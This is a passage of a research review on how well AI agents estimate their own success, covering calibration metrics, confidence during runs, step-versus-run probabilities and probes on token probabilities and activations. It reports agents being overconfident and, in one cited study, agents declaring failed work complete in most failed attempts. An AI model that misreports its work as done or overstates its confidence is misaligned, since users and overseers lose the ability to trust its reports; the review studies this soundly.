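| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

Claude's average estimate fell from 64% to 17%, then rose to 61% once the patch was complete. A good estimator's average would have stayed level across the stages. Claude's estimates probably depended on how finished the work looked, since a half-written fix with failed commands behind it looks worse than a tidy patch.

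Kaddour and colleagues call the decline during the run "cold feet". Confidence fell in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, but it fell about as much in runs that went on to succeed as in runs that failed. Claude's fell by 46 points in successful runs and 38 in failed ones, so a rule to stop when confidence dropped would have ended successful runs at least as readily as failed ones. Gemini was a partial exception, as its AUROC was 0.49 a quarter of the way through the run and 0.64 halfway through.

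Discrimination was poor at the other stages too. The ranges in parentheses are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after, told to find bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

Estimates made before the run separated solved tasks from failed ones slightly better than ordinary reviews of the finished patch did, even though the reviewers had more information. The intervals overlap heavily, so the difference may be due to chance. The pattern was the same for all three models, but they attempted the same 100 tasks, so these aren't three independent tests.

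One case, a task to add a new dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser, shows how extra information could mislead. Before the run, the estimator gave a 45% chance of success and said the main risk was that the agent would have to know the exact name of an internal setting without being able to look it up. After seeing the patch, the reviewer found the logic sound and gave 82%, but code with sound logic can still use the wrong name, and the patch failed.

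Favoritism toward their own work can't be the main reason models overrate patches. In a small test with 25 patches, GPT rated its own 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's 19 points higher than its own, and both models were overconfident about both sets. Asking several models wouldn't have made the predictions much more accurate. Before the runs, all three models made the same pass-or-fail prediction on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

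### Telling the reviewer to look for bugs

A reviewer asked whether a patch works tends to collect reasons why it does. Kaddour and colleagues instead told the reviewer to search for flaws, edge cases and gaps before giving a probability. One failed patch for the book catalog OpenLibrary added a missing identifier to the list of fields that a search retrieves. The ordinary reviewer saw a plausible one-line change and gave it an 85% chance of working. The bug-finding reviewer followed the data further, found that the code that formats the results would still leave the identifier out, and gave the patch 25%.

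Across all tasks, the new instruction reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude and from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

An overconfident reviewer can reduce its expected calibration error (ECE) by lowering every estimate by the same amount, but this doesn't help an engineer decide which patch to check. The review becomes more informative only if estimates fall further for broken patches than for working ones.

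GPT's estimates fell almost uniformly, by 11 points for working patches and 12 for broken ones, and its AUROC did not improve. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points for working patches and 16 for broken ones, and Gemini's fell by 5 and 18. AUROC rose for both Claude and Gemini, so the search for bugs may have found real evidence, as it did for OpenLibrary. With 100 tasks, however, neither difference is statistically significant (*p* = 0.09 for Claude and 0.18 for Gemini).

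A uniform shift doesn't require a second review. Anyone with records of past runs can rescale the stated confidence instead. One common method, Platt scaling, replaces a stated confidence *c* with

1 / (1 + e^−(*ac* + *b*)),

where *a* and *b* are the values that best fit the past outcomes. Changing *b* moves all the estimates up or down, while changing *a* spreads them out or squeezes them together. For GPT's ordinary reviews, this reduced ECE to 0.01, far below the 0.30 that the bug-finding instruction achieved.

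The ECE would probably be higher than 0.01 on new runs. On 100 new runs with a 35% success rate, even a perfectly calibrated estimator would have an ECE of about 0.04 by chance, so the researchers probably fitted the curve to the same runs they scored it on. Platt scaling keeps the estimates in the same order (as long as *a* is positive), so AUROC stays at 0.58. Because GPT's reviews contained so little information about which patches worked, the fitted curve has to give most patches an estimate close to 35%. Like Agent C's estimates in the earlier example, these are calibrated but uninformative.

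Rescaling also works only for the kind of estimate it was fitted to. Claude's estimates were 34 points too high on average when it reviewed finished patches, but 10 points too low three quarters of the way through a run. A correction fitted to the reviews would make the mid-run estimates worse. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that stated confidence was consistently higher than the success rate under three methods of asking. It recommends using such scores to rank runs and rescaling them before treating them as probabilities.

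### Using the estimates to accept or decline work

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether models can use estimates of their own success to make good decisions. They first asked each model to estimate its chance of success on each of 1,140 short Python tasks before writing any code. They had to turn off hidden reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its estimate.

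Every model overestimated its success, though most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident than earlier ones and seemed to be getting better at telling easier and harder tasks apart, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend. Most Claude models still had lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models, so being less overconfident didn't make them better at identifying the tasks they would fail.

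In the next experiment, the model acted as a contractor. It saw nine programming jobs in a row and could accept or decline each one, earning $1 for a correct solution and losing $1 for a wrong one. Its earlier decisions and results stayed in view. Barkan and colleagues arranged 512 such sequences so that the model could solve half of the jobs. The expected profit per job, in dollars, was therefore

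½ × (share of solvable jobs accepted − share of unsolvable jobs accepted).

A model that accepts everything earns nothing on average, as does one that declines everything. Perfect foresight earns 50 cents per job.

Failing on earlier jobs helped some models. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned considerably more on the ninth job than on the first. By the fifth job, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half the jobs, the ideal rate. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behavior, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models, although it was more capable than several of them. Every model continued to predict success on more than half of the jobs.

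The models that earned more did so mainly by accepting fewer jobs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's AUROC did not improve, but profit can rise even if a model ranks jobs exactly as before. For example, a model might accept 90% of solvable jobs and 80% of unsolvable ones, for a profit of 5 cents per job. If it raises its standard and accepts 65% and 35% instead, it earns 15 cents per job.

The models' decisions were consistent with their stated confidence. For each level of accumulated profit, Barkan and colleagues looked for a confidence threshold above which the model accepted jobs and below which it declined them. These thresholds predicted nearly all the decisions. A contractor who cares only about average profit would accept any job with more than a 50% chance of success. The models required more than that, so they were risk averse, and a small drop in stated confidence could make them accept far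 fewer jobs. Their poor decisions came mostly from overestimating their chances of success, not from ignoring their own estimates.

The instructions may explain part of this caution, because they told models to decline jobs they weren't confident about and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. GPT-4.1's lack of response is more striking given this advice, but it's unclear how much the other models would have learned from failure without it. The original models had also either all solved or all failed each job so, as with P(IK), a model could do well just by knowing which tasks are hard for everyone.

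Experience may improve the ranking too if the agent can look up similar past runs. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) tested this on completed runs in AppWorld. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.72 across four models, while an estimate based on similar past runs reached 0.86.

### Why some failures are easier to notice

AppWorld is a difficult case because in failed runs the agent often calls the apps, receives no error message and stops, so nothing looks wrong. In the same study, stated confidence reached an average AUROC of about 0.90 on ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments, and about 0.77 on SWE-bench Verified, which is easier than the related SWE-bench Pro. The study left out the ALFWorld and WebShop environments because failures there were so obvious from the run that every method of asking the model did well.

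An agent doing web research can also see signs of failure, since it can often tell whether it found a page that meets all the question's conditions or settled for a guess. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked agents for their confidence at every step as they searched for answers to hard questions. Across five open-weight models and three benchmarks, confidence at the final step had an average AUROC of 0.85, much higher than Kaddour and colleagues found for coding. That confidence was still far too high, averaging 65% when only 31% of the answers were correct.

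Halfway through the same research runs, agents' average confidence was 77%, and its AUROC was only 0.60. Li and colleagues attribute the low AUROC to agents changing direction. Early confidence often concerned a line of search that the agent later abandoned. On BrowseComp, a set of questions with hard-to-find answers, agents explicitly changed approach at least once in 87% of runs, and 8.5 times per run on average. In terminal tasks, where agents change files as they go and switch approach less often, AUROC at the halfway point was between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested.

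In their final experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to estimate their chance of success after every tool call on 499 coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Only four of the ten were significantly better at telling successes from failures after finishing than after the first step. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly in runs that succeeded and slowly in runs that failed, so successes and failures were easiest to tell apart early on. Models with hidden reasoning turned on did no better than those without it.

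This is the opposite of what Kaddour and colleagues observed in Claude Opus 4.5, whose confidence fell during a run. The studies used different models and tasks, but they also asked for estimates differently. The Sonnet models judged their own work while they were still doing it, whereas Opus read another agent's unfinished work and was told to look for signs of confusion. Whether confidence rises or falls during a run may therefore depend as much on how the question is asked as on the work.

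### Has overconfidence shrunk as models improved?

Rabanser and colleagues made the longest comparison over time, covering 15 models released between early 2024 and May 2026. After each run, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. The tasks came from GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and file handling, and from the airline part of τ-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Such errors can make an agent look overconfident when it solves a task correctly but is marked wrong.

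Calibration improved noticeably in newer models, especially Claude models. Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages the two benchmarks, the agent with the highest accuracy (80%) tied for the worst discrimination (an AUROC of 0.54).

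A model's calibration can improve because its success rate rises to meet its confidence, even if the model hasn't become more cautious. This seems to have happened with OpenAI's models on τ-bench. GPT-5.2 had a success rate of 60% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.27 (Princeton, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*), while GPT-5.5 had a success rate of 80% and an ECE of 0.11 (Princeton, *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*). If both models were overconfident at every level of confidence, their average stated confidence was about 88% and 91%. Confidence would then have risen slightly, while the gap between confidence and success shrank by more than half.

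GPT-5.5 was better than GPT-5.2 at telling its successful runs from its failed ones, with an AUROC of 0.72 compared with 0.57, but the practical gain was small. GPT-5.5's Brier score (lower is better) was 0.156, barely better than the 0.163 it would have scored by stating its true success rate on every run. GPT-5.2 scored 0.305, worse than the 0.239 it would have scored by stating its own true success rate on every run.

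Tests of later models suggest that how well an agent predicts its success depends on its developer as well as its ability. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested agents on questions whose evidence was either easy to find or buried. When the evidence was buried, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported at least 90% confidence in 118 of 123 answers. Its confidence in those 118 averaged 98%, but only 81% were correct. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried. Neither this study nor the Princeton comparison covers GPT-6.

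Among the open-weight models in *Blind Spots* (2026), the strongest was the least overconfident. Before starting terminal tasks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, compared with 38 to 41 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, because Tmax-9B, also a small model, overestimated by only 22 to 24 points. All the models predicted lower success rates on the harder of the two benchmarks, but their actual rates fell further, so their overestimates grew by 2 to 3 points. This suggests that progress on familiar benchmarks may overstate how well calibrated agents will be on harder work.

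Stronger agents may also fail in ways that are harder to notice. On the professional engineering tasks in *EngiWorld* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol ended 87% of its failed attempts by declaring the work complete, compared with 74% for Claude Opus 5 and 40% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Weaker models more often ran out of turns, which anyone can detect without asking the agent how confident it is.

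## How does confidence in single steps relate to confidence in a whole run?

In most tests, agents gave poor estimates of their chance of success over a whole run. A single step is easier to judge, since an agent usually has a fair idea whether it can open a file or run a search. Multiplying an agent's confidence in each step gives a reliable estimate for the run only if the steps succeed or fail independently, which they usually don't. With ten steps at 95% each, this calculation would give the run about a 60% chance.

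### Why multiplying goes wrong

Lin and colleagues use a coin example to prove that no formula can reliably calculate a run's chance of success from the agent's confidence in each step alone. Suppose a run has two steps and succeeds only if both do, and both steps succeed if a single coin flip lands heads. Each step succeeds half the time, so an agent that states 50% confidence in each is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying the two confidences gives 25%, but the run succeeds 50% of the time. Now suppose the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails. The agent is still calibrated at each step and the product is still 25%, but the run can never succeed. The step confidences are the same in both cases, while the run's chance of success is 50% in the first and zero in the second.

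The missing quantity is the correlation between the steps. If they succeed with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their outcomes have correlation *ρ*, the chance that both succeed is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

For two steps at 90% with a correlation of 0.5, this gives a probability of 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.855 that both succeed, compared with 0.81 if they were independent. Such correlations arise easily. An agent that has understood a bug will probably find the right file and make the right edit, while one that has misread the bug report may do neither.

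### The hazard at each step

Multiplication does work with a different set of numbers. In the example, the second step succeeds in 95% of the runs where the first one did (0.855 / 0.9), and 0.9 × 0.95 is the correct 0.855. Repeating this for a run of *T* steps gives

P(every step succeeds) = (1 − *λ*₁)(1 − *λ*₂) … (1 − *λ*_T),

where *λ*ₜ is the *hazard*, the chance that step *t* fails given that all earlier steps succeeded. The term comes from survival analysis, the statistics of how long patients live or machines last. The rule is exact whatever the correlations. With a constant hazard of 1%, an agent gets through 100 steps without a failure 37% of the time.

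Lin and colleagues also derive how far the hazard departs from a step's ordinary failure rate. Let *p* be the step's success rate over all runs, *R* the chance that all earlier steps succeeded, and *ρ* the correlation between success at this step and success at all the earlier ones. The step's success rate after a clean start is higher than *p* by

*ρ*√(*p*(1 − *p*)) √((1 − *R*)/*R*).

The last factor grows as clean runs become rare. For a step that succeeds 90% of the time and a correlation of 0.1, the difference is 1 percentage point when 90% of runs are still clean and 9 points when only 10% are. A correlation that has little effect over three steps can therefore have a large effect over fifty.

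The hazard at late steps is also hard to measure, because only runs that have not already failed provide evidence. With a 5% hazard at each step, about 77 of 1,000 runs get through 50 steps.

### What happens when agents repair their mistakes

The hazard rule gives the run's chance of success only if the run succeeds exactly when every step does. This assumes that no failed step can be repaired, but agents often repair their mistakes. A coding agent might mistype a command, read the error message and type it correctly. The run can still succeed despite the failed step, so multiplying the steps' chances of success would understate the run's chance.

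One could keep the rule by counting a step as successful whenever the run can still succeed afterward. The mistyped command would then count as a success, and deleting the only copy of a database would count as a failure. But labeling a step would be as hard as judging the run, because nobody can observe during a run whether success is still possible.

Lin and colleagues measured how often an agent recovers from a failed step in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents do chores through text commands. ALFWorld's built-in planner computes the shortest remaining route to the goal, and they counted a step as failed if it made that route longer. Qwen3.5-9B made 512 attempts of up to 50 steps each, and 201 of them contained a failed step. In 60% of those, the agent later got the route back to its earlier length, but only 10% ended in success. Lin and colleagues attribute the low success rate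 to the steps used to undo the mistakes, though harder games may also have caused both the mistakes and the failed attempts.

About 22% of the runs without a failed step still failed. An agent can wander until it runs out of steps without ever getting further from its goal. So in ALFWorld, the chance that every step succeeded was not the same as the chance that the run succeeded.

### Overconfidence and correlation

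Overconfidence in single steps also makes the product too high. Positive correlation between steps makes it too low, so the two errors can mask each other. Suppose an agent states 92.5% confidence for each of two steps that actually succeed 90% of the time, with a correlation of 0.5. The product is 85.6%, almost exactly the true 85.5%, but the errors may not cancel on the next task.

Lin and colleagues compared the error from overconfidence with the error from treating answers as independent. They had a model answer chains of four unrelated questions and counted a chain as a success if all four answers were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for the product of the four confidences. Answers were measurably correlated only for math questions in one shared conversation, where the correlation was 0.089. In that setting, overconfidence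 raised the product by 47 percentage points and correlation offset about 5 of them. A simple model trained to predict the chain's outcome from the same four confidences removed most of the error.

Correlation mattered more in ALFWorld, where each action changes what the agent can do next. Among runs that lasted 20 steps, 62% had no failed step, while multiplying the step success rates gives 49%. Some of this difference arises because certain games are easier at every step, so the researchers also compared repeated attempts at the same game. There, the correlation between succeeding at a step and having no earlier failures was only 0.035, but it rose to 0.395 under a stricter definition of success that required every step to make progress. Qwen was also underconfident about its steps in ALFWorld, by 22 points early in the run and 31 points late. Underconfidence and ignoring the correlation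 therefore both lowered the estimate obtained by multiplying its step confidences.

### The last, lowest or average confidence

A simpler summary might avoid these problems. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) compares the last, lowest and average confidence in a run. If an agent states 95%, 60%, 90% and 95% over four steps, the last is 95%, the lowest is 60% and the average is 85%, while the product is 49%. The lowest has some theoretical support. If the step probabilities are accurate and no failed step can be repaired, the run's chance of success can't be higher than the lowest of them.

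The table gives the results for a standard agent in ALFWorld and in WebShop, a simulated online store.

| Summary | ALFWorld AUROC | ALFWorld ECE | WebShop AUROC | WebShop ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.913 | 0.306 | 0.863 | 0.335 |
| Average | 0.783 | 0.286 | 0.758 | 0.342 |
| Lowest | 0.667 | 0.255 | 0.608 | 0.329 |

Confidence at the last step was by far the best at separating successful runs from failed ones, but the lowest confidence at any step was slightly better calibrated. Failures in these environments are easy to spot by the end, which helps in judging a completed run but not in deciding whether to stop one halfway.

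Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *SAUP* that averaging uncertainty over all steps worked better than using the last step alone when agents answered questions by searching. With Llama 3 8B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, averaging raised AUROC from 0.664 to 0.695. The root mean square, which gives more weight to very uncertain steps, raised it to 0.717. *SAUP* measured uncertainty from token probabilities, which the next section covers, rather than from stated confidence. The task probably matters too, because a final answer to a factual question doesn't show whether it is correct.

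### Carrying uncertainty forward

An average treats all steps alike, although doubt about a decisive step matters more than doubt about a trivial one. SAUP, the method that Zhao and colleagues propose, multiplies the uncertainty *U* of each step by a weight *W* before combining the *N* steps:

run uncertainty = √((1/*N*) Σ(*W*ᵢ*U*ᵢ)²).

The weight depends on how far the agent seems to have drifted from the question and how well its latest observation fits its action. A small statistical model, trained on hand-labeled steps, uses these signals to estimate whether the agent is on track, somewhat off or far off. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several inferences, SAUP had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.81 across three models, compared with 0.58 to 0.72 for the unweighted root mean square. The gains on MMLU, a set of exam questions, were only 1 to 5 points, and on HotpotQA with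 GPT-4o the weights made the result slightly worse.

*UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025) splits a step's uncertainty into a part that arises at that step and a part inherited from earlier decisions. Suppose an agent is equally likely to open either of two files, and the file it opens determines which of two edits it makes. Once the agent has opened a file, the edit looks certain. At the start of the run, the two edits are equally likely, and all of that uncertainty comes from the choice of file. In general, the uncertainty (entropy) of a decision equals its entropy given the earlier decisions plus the information that the earlier decisions provide about it.

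Measuring the inherited uncertainty exactly would require exploring every branch. UProp instead samples ten complete runs, with ten alternative decisions at each step, and estimates the inherited uncertainty from how much the alternatives differ. On tasks in a Linux system, its average AUROC was 0.771, compared with 0.748 for the best method that averaged over steps. Removing the inherited part reduced AUROC by 4 to 7 points. The sampling takes a lot of computation, and repeating a run that sends emails would send them again. Samples can also disagree harmlessly when several routes work. An agent that makes the same mistake every time will look certain.

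These methods produce a score but don't change what the agent does. Zhang and colleagues have the agent write down its confidence and the reason for any doubt at each step, and keep both in its memory. In ALFWorld, this alone reduced the ECE of the lowest step confidence from 0.255 to 0.104, but raised the success rate only from 63.6% to 65.7%. Success reached 74.3% when low confidence also triggered reflection, in which the agent searched for a better action. This full system solved an additional 14.3% of the tasks but failed 3.6% that the standard agent had solved. Reflection often raised confidence more in failing runs than in successful ones, so it sometimes strengthened a mistaken plan.

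A written doubt may go out of date as the agent learns more. In *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each step passes on a list of candidate answers with a probability for each, along with a compressed copy of the model's internal activity. A trained network revises the list when new evidence arrives. If an earlier step gave one answer 70% and another 30%, evidence favoring the second by four to one would change these to 37% and 63%. A score of 70% alone would signal doubt without identifying the other answer.

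Shi and colleagues compared LProp with the three other methods on four question sets and two models, and LProp had the highest AUROC in all eight settings. It also used 61% fewer tokens on average than the method of Zhang and colleagues and 71% fewer than UProp. But Shi and colleagues had trained LProp for these tests, in which one step's findings go to another step along with new evidence. On StrategyQA, SAUP scored only 0.51, far below the figures Zhao and colleagues reported with other models and a different setup. So the comparison is better evidence that these methods transfer poorly than that LProp would perform best on long agent runs. LProp also needs access to a model's internal activity, which most commercial providers don't offer.

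### Checking estimates at every checkpoint

An agent can also make a new estimate at each step of how likely the whole run is to succeed, which avoids having to combine confidences from single steps. Lin and colleagues propose grading these estimates with *trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error* (TC-ECE), which pairs the estimate at every checkpoint of every run with that run's final outcome and computes ECE over all the pairs.

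They calculated it for four combinations of model and task. The gaps in the table are stated confidence minus actual success rate, in percentage points, so positive numbers mean overconfidence.

| Model and task | TC-ECE | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.125 | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 0.248 | +24.5 | +60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.209 | −11.7 | +42.0 |
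| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.650 | +30.1 | +83.2 |

Overconfidence was worst late in the run in all four cases, although Gemini's late figure is based on only 13 checkpoints. Most runs still going near the limit fail, and the models didn't lower their estimates enough to reflect this.

A pooled score can hide miscalibration because early underconfidence and late overconfidence partly cancel. When Lin and colleagues rescaled Qwen's HotpotQA estimates with a single correction for all steps, TC-ECE fell from 0.125 to 0.028, but the gap late in the run barely changed. They recommend reporting the gap separately for each part of the run, with its sign.

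They also compared the estimates with a baseline that used only the step number. In ALFWorld, the baseline's AUROC was 0.755 on Qwen's runs and 0.768 on Llama's, while the models' estimates scored 0.533 and 0.293. On HotpotQA, Qwen's estimates were about as good as the baseline. Gemini's were better than the baseline, because its runs were all so short that the step number carried almost no information. The product of Qwen's step confidences also did well in ALFWorld, at 0.732, probably because a product of numbers below 1 shrinks with every step and so reflects how many steps have been taken.

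The baseline can't distinguish between runs at the same step, so it is less useful than its scores suggest. Pooling early and late checkpoints may also explain why Llama scored below chance. If its confidence rose during long, failing runs, their late checkpoints would rank above the early checkpoints of successful runs, even if its confidence at any given step was higher for successful runs than for failing ones.

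## Do token probabilities and internal activations reveal more than the agent's own words?

Most of the estimates so far came from asking an agent how confident it is. Researchers can also look for signs of failure in the probability the model gave each word it wrote, the differences between repeated attempts, and the activity inside the network. Simple summaries of word probabilities have usually predicted success less well than the agent's own statements. Classifiers trained on those probabilities or on internal activity have done better in several tests, but much of what they detect appears to be task difficulty.

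### What each signal measures and what it costs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each one, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one. Suppose the three tokens in an agent's command had probabilities of 90%, 80% and 50%. Their product, 36%, is the chance of writing exactly that command. The product shrinks as text gets longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which is 71% here. They can also use entropy, which measures how evenly the model spread its probability over the alternatives.

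Token probabilities measure how likely the model is to write particular words, not how likely its action is to succeed. A model choosing between two equivalent commands may give each a low probability, although both would work. It may also give a wrong file name a very high probability because that name appeared a few lines earlier.

Comparing repeated attempts can also reveal likely errors. If an agent handles the same refund request four times and reaches four different outcomes, at least some of the attempts are probably wrong. This requires only the agent's text, but three extra attempts roughly quadruple the cost of a run.

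Activations are the numbers a network computes on the way from its input to the next token. Each layer of a mid-sized model produces several thousand of them for every token. A *probe* multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Researchers fit the weights to past runs with known outcomes.

| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost on a run |
|---|---|---|
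| Stated confidence | The agent's text | One more question, or a few words per step |
| Token probabilities | A provider that returns them | Almost none |
| Agreement between attempts | The agent's text, and a task that can be repeated safely | A full run per extra attempt |
| Activations | The model's weights | Almost none, after training the probe |

*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* estimates that applying its probe to an action takes less than 0.05 milliseconds. But fast serving software discards activations right after using them, so the researchers had to feed each recorded run through the model again to recover them. A company could avoid this second pass by modifying the software.

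### Holistic Trajectory Calibration

Averaging all the token probabilities in a run hides when the model was uncertain. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) presents a method that keeps more of this information, called Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC). HTC summarizes the token probabilities within each step, for example by their average and variation, then describes how these summaries change over the run using 48 features in four families.

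| Family | Number of features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | 19 | Average change in confidence between steps, largest drop |
| Position | 14 | Average confidence and its spread in the first and last steps |
| Stability | 10 | How much token confidence varies within steps |
| Structure | 5 | Number of steps, average tokens per step |

A logistic model converts the 48 features into a success probability. It uses the same S-shaped curve as Platt scaling, but its input is a weighted sum of the features instead of a single stated confidence. One version keeps all 48 features, while a reduced version penalizes nonzero weights, which removes most of the features on some benchmarks and leaves between 5 and 23 on average. The model is simple because labeled runs are expensive to collect. When trained on only 100 to 400 runs, neural networks that read the raw probabilities were less accurate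 and less consistent than the logistic model.

Zhang and colleagues tested HTC on agents that wrote Python code to search the web and do calculations. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the final answers, agreeing with human experts 90 to 95% of the time. The table shows results for the reduced version of HTC, trained on other runs from the same benchmark.

| Benchmark | Tasks | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
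| MATH500 | Competition mathematics | 0.816 | 0.048 |
| SimpleQA | Factual questions | 0.752 | 0.068 |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions | 0.749 | 0.059 |
| HotpotQA | Questions that combine facts | 0.729 | 0.082 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.706 | 0.102 |
| GAIA | Web browsing and file handling | 0.686 | 0.142 |
| StrategyQA | Yes-or-no questions requiring inference | 0.665 | 0.055 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions | 0.644 | 0.031 |

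HTC's AUROC was about 10 points higher than that of stated confidence, which scored 0.655 on SimpleQA and 0.593 on GPQA. On Humanity's Last Exam, HTC reduced ECE from 0.656 to 0.031 but raised AUROC only from 0.614 to 0.644. Most of the ECE reduction probably came from learning how rarely the agent succeeded.

A model trained on MMLU-Pro ranked runs on Humanity's Last Exam by their likelihood of success as well as one trained on that exam (AUROC 0.645). But its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.504, because its probabilities were suited to much easier questions. A model trained on SimpleQA did well on both measures when tested on HotpotQA, but on GPQA its AUROC was only 0.629, compared with 0.706 for a model trained on GPQA.

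Training on a wider mix of tasks improved calibration. Zhang and colleagues trained one general model on seven benchmarks and tested it on GAIA, the only one of the eight designed for long tasks with several tools. The general model's ECE was 0.118, better than the 0.142 of a model trained on GAIA itself, probably because GAIA provided only 165 runs. But its AUROC was worse, at 0.647 compared with 0.686.

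### Reading activations during a run

*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* compared HTC with two methods that use activations. The first, Latent Trajectory Dynamics, measures how the activations change as the agent reads the task, reasons, acts and receives feedback. It treats the activations at each of these points as a position in space and computes 28 features, such as the distance between consecutive positions and the straight-line distance from start to finish divided by the total distance traveled. A logistic model then predicts success from these features.

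The second method, the Action Representation Probe, doesn't use this movement. It takes the final layer's activations at the last token of each action, just before the environment executes it, and averages them over the run. Principal component analysis reduces the average to 64 numbers, which a logistic model uses to predict success. The researchers left out the final "submit" command so that the probe couldn't rely on how the run ended.

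They tested both methods on three small open models, using 200 tasks in a Linux shell (Bash), 1,014 database queries (SQL) and 971 short Python problems. The agents had at most ten turns per task. The table gives AUROC. Its first results column uses the average token probability over the run.

| Model and task | Token probability | HTC | Change in activations | Action probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
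| Qwen 14B, Bash | 0.627 | 0.743 | 0.761 | 0.814 |
| Qwen 14B, SQL | 0.624 | 0.743 | 0.771 | 0.842 |
| Qwen 14B, Python | 0.555 | 0.655 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Qwen 7B, Bash | 0.510 | 0.575 | 0.629 | 0.704 |
| Qwen 7B, SQL | 0.702 | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.837 |
| Qwen 7B, Python | 0.509 | 0.684 | 0.659 | 0.718 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, Bash | 0.482 | 0.698 | 0.727 | 0.650 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, SQL | 0.454 | 0.726 | 0.624 | 0.788 |
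| DeepSeek 6.7B, Python | 0.520 | 0.645 | 0.670 | 0.784 |

The action probe was best in eight of the nine pairs, with an average AUROC of 0.76. The exception, DeepSeek on Bash, had only about 45 successful runs, so that result may be due to chance. Average token probability did only slightly better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.55.

Access to activations did not guarantee better predictions. Latent Trajectory Dynamics, which uses activations, averaged 0.70, the same as HTC, which needs only token probabilities. The content of the activations when the agent acted was more informative than how much they had changed.

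The probe's advantage was also modest in absolute terms. Its best Brier score was 0.144, for Qwen 14B on SQL, where always predicting the 71.3% success rate would have scored 0.205. It is unclear whether the results apply to current agents, which run on far larger models and often work for hundreds of turns. The study also didn't collect the agents' own confidence estimates, so it doesn't show whether the probe would have beaten them.

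### Compared with asking the agent

*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) compared token probabilities, repeated attempts and self-reports on the same runs. Five models, including GPT-4o-mini and MiniMax-M3, worked on the three tau2-bench customer service domains and on BFCL-v4, a benchmark of tool use over several turns. Each model made one main attempt at every task and three more to measure agreement. It gave its self-report by reading the record of its main attempt and judging whether it had succeeded.

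The researchers tried several versions of most methods. The table takes the version with the highest AUROC for each combination of model and benchmark, then averages over the combinations.

| Method | Average AUROC of the best version |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.628 |
| Self-report | 0.691 |
| Agreement between the tools used | 0.705 |
| Agreement between closing messages | 0.603 |
| Agreement on the outcome, judged by another model | 0.686 |

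Picking each method's best version after seeing the results favors methods with many versions. Token probabilities had at least a dozen versions and self-reports only two, yet self-reports still scored higher. Agreement between tools had four versions, which may explain its small lead. In practice, a user has to choose one version in advance. On the tau2-bench domains, the best single choice for token probabilities averaged 0.53 and the self-report measure P(True) averaged 0.59, neither much better than guessing.

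Token probabilities were unreliable partly because the result depended on how the researchers combined the turns. For Qwen3.5-9B in the telecom domain, averaging the probability of each turn's action gave an AUROC of 0.73, but using only the first turn gave 0.23, meaning higher confidence went with failure. Of the 240 results for token probabilities, 91 were below 0.5. Many of these were probably due to chance, since the margin of error was typically about ±0.10, but in 21 cases the whole confidence interval was below 0.5.

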